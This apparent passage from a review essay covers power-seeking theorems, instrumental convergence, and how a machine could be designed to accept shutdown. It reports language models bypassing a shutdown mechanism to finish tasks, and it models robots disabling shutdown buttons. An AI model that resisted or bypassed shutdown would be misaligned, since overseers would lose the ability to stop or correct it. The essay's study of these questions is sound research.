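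Most of these choices were also only statements. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time. That is far from random, but it leaves more than a third of the answers unpredicted. To test whether a model pursues an outcome it says it prefers, researchers would need to give it a task in which it can bring that outcome about, then change what it has to do to get there, as Kenton and colleagues did with the mouse and the cheese.

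## What utility maximisation predicts about artificial agents

Even if we knew that a delivery drone maximises a utility function, we would know little about what it will do. As Levine points out, the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. Its behaviour also depends on its beliefs, since a drone with a harmless goal but an inaccurate map may set the pizza down in traffic.

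Assuming only that the drone maximises some utility function rules out nothing, because some such function fits any behaviour, even that of Shah's twitching robot. If we fix the list of outcomes in advance, the assumption rules out only certain combinations of choices, such as those that violate transitivity. We still can't predict the drone's first choice, or whether it would fight for more batteries.

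That requires a premise about the content of its goals. The premise could be specific to this drone or apply to goals in general. Bostrom and Omohundro argued that some means are useful for almost any goal. Bostrom calls this claim instrumental convergence, and his examples of such means include survival, resources and keeping one's present goals. Survival is useful, for instance, because a machine can't pursue its goals once it no longer exists. If he is right, the orthogonality thesis is less of an obstacle to prediction, because machines with very different goals would behave alike in some important ways.

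### One final state or three

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalised this idea in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent moves between states, receives a reward that depends on its current state, and follows a policy that earns as much reward as possible.

For example, an agent at a fork can go left to one final state or right to a choice of three. It cares only about which final state it reaches. We know nothing else about its preferences, so we draw a utility for each final state independently from the same distribution. Each of the four states is then equally likely to have the highest utility. Three of them are on the right, so going right is best with probability 3/4.

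We can drop the assumption of independence. Any four different utilities, say 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, of which 6 put the highest on the left and 18 put it on the right. Whenever an assignment favours left, swapping the left state's utility with that of a state on the right produces one that favours right, so the assignments favouring left can never outnumber those favouring right.

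Turner and colleagues prove general versions of this result. In one, an agent that cares about its long-run average reward must choose between two separate sets of places to end up. If the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one, then for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

Shutdown usually corresponds to a single state with no way out, so most reward functions in this sense favour avoiding it. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player caught by a ghost is stuck on one "game over" screen, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other states. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's own scoring.

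Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state roughly as the reward it could obtain from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. In our example, if utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of the three states on the right is worth 3/4 on average, and the state on the left is worth 1/2.

A choice that gives more power is not always more likely to be best. Suppose one road leads straight to two of three towns, and another reaches all three but takes longer to get to those two. The second road gives more power, because the best of three towns is worth 3/4 on average and the best of two is worth 2/3. The first road is still the better choice with probability 2/3, the chance that it leads to the agent's favourite town.

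The theorems apply only to perfectly optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. "Most" also means most rearrangements, each counted equally, but designers are not equally likely to choose each one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They add that even a designer trying to specify a good reward may find it hard to avoid one that makes harmful power-seeking worthwhile.

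### Three buttons that do nothing

Now suppose there are three buttons beside the final state on the left. They do nothing, but an agent that goes left has to press one. If utilities attach to final states, going right is still best with probability 3/4.

Suppose instead that the agent assigns utilities to whole histories. Going left can then lead to three histories, one for each button, and so can going right. If we draw all six utilities independently from the same distribution, the probability that going right is best falls to 1/2. With nine buttons on the left, it would be 3/12, or 1/4, even though the extra buttons don't let the agent accomplish anything more.

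As with Maurice's two ways of staying at home, the answer depends on which differences count. If the utility of a history is the utility of its final state plus a tiny amount for the button, the probability is close to 3/4 again. It seems reasonable to assume that hardly any agent would care which idle button it pressed, but the argument was supposed to work without assumptions about what agents value.

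Another reply is that idle details are everywhere. If there are three buttons beside each of the four final states, left has three histories and right has nine, so the probability is 3/4 even if every history gets its own independent utility. The extra detail changes the probability only when one side has more of it per final state than the other.

Shutdown is a case of this kind, because a machine that is off can make no more choices. Suppose a machine can either shut down now, which leads to one possible history, or carry on and make nine more choices between two acts, which leads to 2⁹ = 512 possible histories. If each history's utility is drawn independently at random, carrying on is the better option with probability 512/513.

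We could then be almost sure that the machine would stay on, but we would know nothing about what it would do next, since all 512 histories are equally likely to be its favourite. It would be no more likely to gather resources than to waste them, unless gathering them gave it more histories to choose from.

### When more power is more attractive

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, starts from weaker assumptions about goals. An agent faces a finite tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes, and it maximises expected utility. Tarsney is sceptical of the coherence argument for expecting this of advanced machines, and simply assumes it. We draw the agent's utility function at random, subject to three conditions:

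- No outcome is favoured: swapping the utilities of any two outcomes gives a function that is just as likely.
- No utility function is ruled out in advance.
- The agent is almost certain not to be indifferent between all outcomes.

Tarsney defines an agent as having more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries over outcomes. He compares four ways to define "wider" precisely. Suppose the agent can choose between positions A and B.

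| How A gives more power than B | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| A offers all of B's lotteries and some others | Chooses A more often than B |
| A offers all of B's lotteries and room to improve on each in every direction | Almost certainly chooses A |
| A offers a copy of B's lotteries, with the outcomes relabelled, and some others | Chooses A at least as often as B |
| A offers such a copy and room to improve on each lottery in every direction | Chooses A more often than B |

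Survival roughly fits the first row of the table and usually fits the second. An agent that no longer exists gets a single lottery, which it could normally have had by surviving and doing nothing. Free information also never reduces an agent's options, because the agent can ignore it. More money or computing power may fit the second row if it would help with any goal at all.

The third row is weaker because extra options can be useless. Suppose going up gives a 1/2 chance of outcome X, 1/3 of Y and 1/6 of Z. Going down gives a choice between two lotteries, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The first is the upper lottery with X and Y swapped, so going down offers a relabelled copy of the upper lottery plus an extra option. But an agent that prefers X to Y goes up and one that prefers Y to X goes down, so a random agent is equally likely to do either.

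Many real choices fit none of the four rows, because most actions close off some possibilities and open others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict the choices of random agents. In a four-outcome version of his argument, an agent in position A can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In position B, it can raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

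| What the agent values | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that finds only one outcome bad wants to be able to prevent it, while an agent that finds only one outcome good wants to be able to make it more likely. Neither ability is simply greater than the other, so we need to know something about an agent's values to predict which it would choose.

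The prediction is stronger for a machine that could gain something close to absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any utility maximiser would find such power attractive, unless its prospects were already very good or it would lose a great deal by trying. Tarsney thinks we may learn rather little from instrumental convergence in a world of many rivals where nobody can hope for such power.

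An agent can also have power in this sense without reducing anyone else's. If friends are ordering a pizza and each would give way to any request, each has absolute power over the toppings. People lose power to a machine only if its goals differ from theirs and it does not give way.

### Gallow's three biases

Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, but few people try to become one, because the attempt takes time and usually fails. J. Dmitri Gallow uses a similar example to distinguish the claim that power would be useful to have from the claim that it would be rational to pursue, and Thorstad draws the same distinction in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Only the second claim lets us predict what an agent will do.

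Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random. Sia may care about every detail of how the world goes, including her own actions along the way, such as pressing a button that does nothing. For any two acts available in a one-off decision, her desires are then equally likely to favour either one. If she has n acts to choose from, the probability that she chooses any given act is at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹.

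This is compatible with the fork example. Going left is as likely to beat any particular plan on the right as to lose to it, but three of the four plans begin by going right. So random desires can make some first steps more likely than others even though they favour no plan over any other. Gallow finds three ways this or something similar happens.

First, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Suppose she can have one outcome for certain or either of two gambles, each with an even chance of two further outcomes. If we draw the utilities of all five outcomes from the same normal distribution, she takes the certain outcome about 37% of the time and each gamble about 32% of the time. A gamble averages two utilities, which makes an extreme value less likely, and the best option usually has an extreme value. (The certain outcome is also more likely to be the worst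 of the three.)

Second, Sia is often more likely to keep her desires than to change them. Suppose that if she keeps them she can later choose between prizes a and b, and that if she changes them she will certainly choose a. The three possible outcomes are getting a with changed desires, getting a with her current desires, and getting b with her current desires. If the utilities of these outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so she keeps her desires with probability 2/3. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals. Gallow's calculation doesn't depend on such a requirement, because it assumes that Sia compares the results of her choices.

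Third, Sia tends to make choices that leave her more choices later. If she sees five prizes, one a day, and must take exactly one, she will pass up the first with probability 4/5.

These biases differ from a bias towards survival or resources. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Gallow shows that, other things being equal, random desires make her much more likely to start by playing, because playing leads to more later choices.

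The biases can also conflict. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow replies to readers of an earlier draft that an act which opens up more choices is the first step of more plans, but that those plans may leave more to chance. He could not say which effect would be stronger in their example.

Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains some truth but at best weakly supports the idea that a superintelligent machine would by default cause a catastrophe. An act can become more likely and still be unlikely. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very few would say either.

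The claim that power is useful for most goals depends on an account of what it means to promote a goal. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* casts doubt on whether the existing accounts support the version of this claim that implies danger.

### Where goals come from

All these results assume that we draw the agent's goals at random. But developers train machines for particular tasks, and, as Gallow says before setting the point aside, such a machine is more likely to want to perform its task than to have one of the countless other possible desires. Tarsney likewise says he has given no reason to think that real systems will have anything like random goals.

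In the fork example, suppose training makes it 90% likely that the agent most wants the state on the left. The agent then has at most a 10% chance of going right. The theorem about rearrangements is still true, since 18 of the 24 favour right, but it no longer helps us predict what this agent will do.

This objection is a good reason not to treat 3/4 as a forecast, but it doesn't show that trained machines are safe. Training could just as well favour goals that make power more useful than a random goal would. Bales describes a utility function that gives 1 for every chess game won, with no limit on when, where or how many. An agent with this goal would have good reason to survive and gather resources. Gallow, by contrast, imagines an agent that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, so stopping to gather resources would delay what it wants.

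Gallow asks his critics which probabilities they would use instead of his. The best answer would come from evidence about real systems and the tasks developers train them on. Bales suggests that research on current methods for building AI could help if future methods descend from them. But an agent can also acquire a goal after training. Levine reports that in the Hugging Face incident, another AI agent supplied the goal of hacking the site.

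### A machine that accepts being switched off

Designers can influence a machine's preferences to some extent, as well as predict them. One thing they want is a machine that people can switch off. Benavoli and colleagues describe the problem as building a machine that shuts down when someone presses a button, neither prevents nor causes the press, and otherwise does its job well.

Schlatter and colleagues gave language models a series of tasks and warned them that they would be shut down when they began the next one. Some models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes bypassed the shutdown mechanism so that they could finish. Most models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow the shutdown when it was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

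A model that valued finishing its tasks more than obeying might behave this way, but so might a model that was unsure which instruction to follow. The difference between the two prompts is also hard to explain if the models simply ranked the developer's instructions highest.

A utility maximiser can have a reason to defer to people if it is trying to promote their preferences but does not know what they are. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot that can act at once, do nothing, or let a human decide. Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −20, and that the human will judge correctly 90% of the time. Letting the human decide then has an expected value of 4.6, compared with −2 for acting at once and 0 for doing nothing, so the robot does best by deferring.

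- Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Doing nothing is worth 0.
- Letting the human decide is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 20 = 4.6.

The robot therefore defers. If it were certain that the action was worth 10, deferring would be worth only 9, so it would act without asking. Benavoli and colleagues prove that when the human sometimes makes mistakes, the robot stays under supervision only if it accounts for its uncertainty about what the human wants.

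Thornley found a more general difficulty. A robot that prefers the shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and a robot that prefers it pressed will try to get them to press it. A robot that discriminates between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

For example, suppose that finishing a task is worth 5 to a robot and that shutting down earns it a fixed bonus. The robot would rather carry on if the bonus is less than 5, whatever anyone tells it, and would rather shut down before doing any work if the bonus is more than 5. Benavoli and colleagues therefore make the value of shutting down depend on the instruction, so that the robot gains by following it, whether it is told to shut down or carry on. They also give the instruction absolute priority over the task.

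This could still create a bad incentive if the robot starts by minimising its chance of disobeying. If it is slightly more likely to fail at shutting down on command than at carrying on, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the button, because it is more likely to obey if they don't. The designer would have to make the robot care about obeying whatever instruction it receives without caring which one it receives.

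Thornley would rather use preferential gaps. Suppose a robot judges outcomes by two standards, like the agent choosing between law and the clarinet, and prefers one option to another only if both standards favour it. Working scores 6 on the first standard and 4 on the second, while shutting down scores 4 and 6. If the robot leaves the button alone, someone will press it with 50% probability. The robot can also disable the button, which lowers the score by 0.1 on each standard.

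| | Leave the button alone | Disable it |
|---|---|---|
| Original task | 5, 5 | 5.9, 3.9 |
| Task worth 0.3 more on each standard | 5.15, 5.15 | 6.2, 4.2 |

The robot has no preference between leaving the button alone and disabling it, and making the task a little more valuable doesn't change this. A robot that is indifferent between working and shutting down, and values both at 5, would behave differently. It would leave the button alone if disabling it meant losing 0.1 in value. But if the task became worth 5.3, disabling the button would be worth 5.2 and leaving it alone 5.15, so the robot would disable it.

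But a gap in the robot's preferences still allows it to disable the button. The designer would have to add a rule for what the robot does when its preferences don't decide the matter, such as leaving the button alone unless it prefers to disable it.

### Other models of advanced AI

Researchers have often assumed that advanced systems will maximise expected utility, and that any safety method must therefore be compatible with expected utility theory. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects this assumption and proposes AI tools whose preferences are "locally coherent" but do not fit any single utility function.

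A translation program might prefer an accurate translation of a letter to an inaccurate one, and the same for a contract, but have no preference between translating the letter and translating the contract, or about whether anyone used the program tomorrow. It would therefore have no reason to look for more work or to resist being replaced.

A tool with limited preferences may be less useful than an agent that can weigh very different jobs against one another. Tarsney expects people to build increasingly agentic systems because machines that carry out complex plans on their own can replace human labour. Even if limited preferences turn out to be safer, some developers will have a commercial reason to give their systems broader ones.

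Bales suggests that once we know enough about a system's goals for expected utility theory to make useful predictions, this knowledge may matter more than the theory. He would still keep the theory as one of several models. The others could include a looser idea of goal-directedness, game theory for how machines, people and institutions respond to one another, and predictive processing, a model of the mind from cognitive science. He expects all these models to be limited, because they describe a technology that does not yet exist.

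A machine can be dangerous without maximising expected utility. It might be unable to rank many pairs of outcomes but still prefer any future in which it controls the power grid to any in which people do. Grace argues, without using expected utility theory, that machines that pursue goals very competently will probably be better than us at getting what they want, so there is a serious risk if they want something different from what we want.
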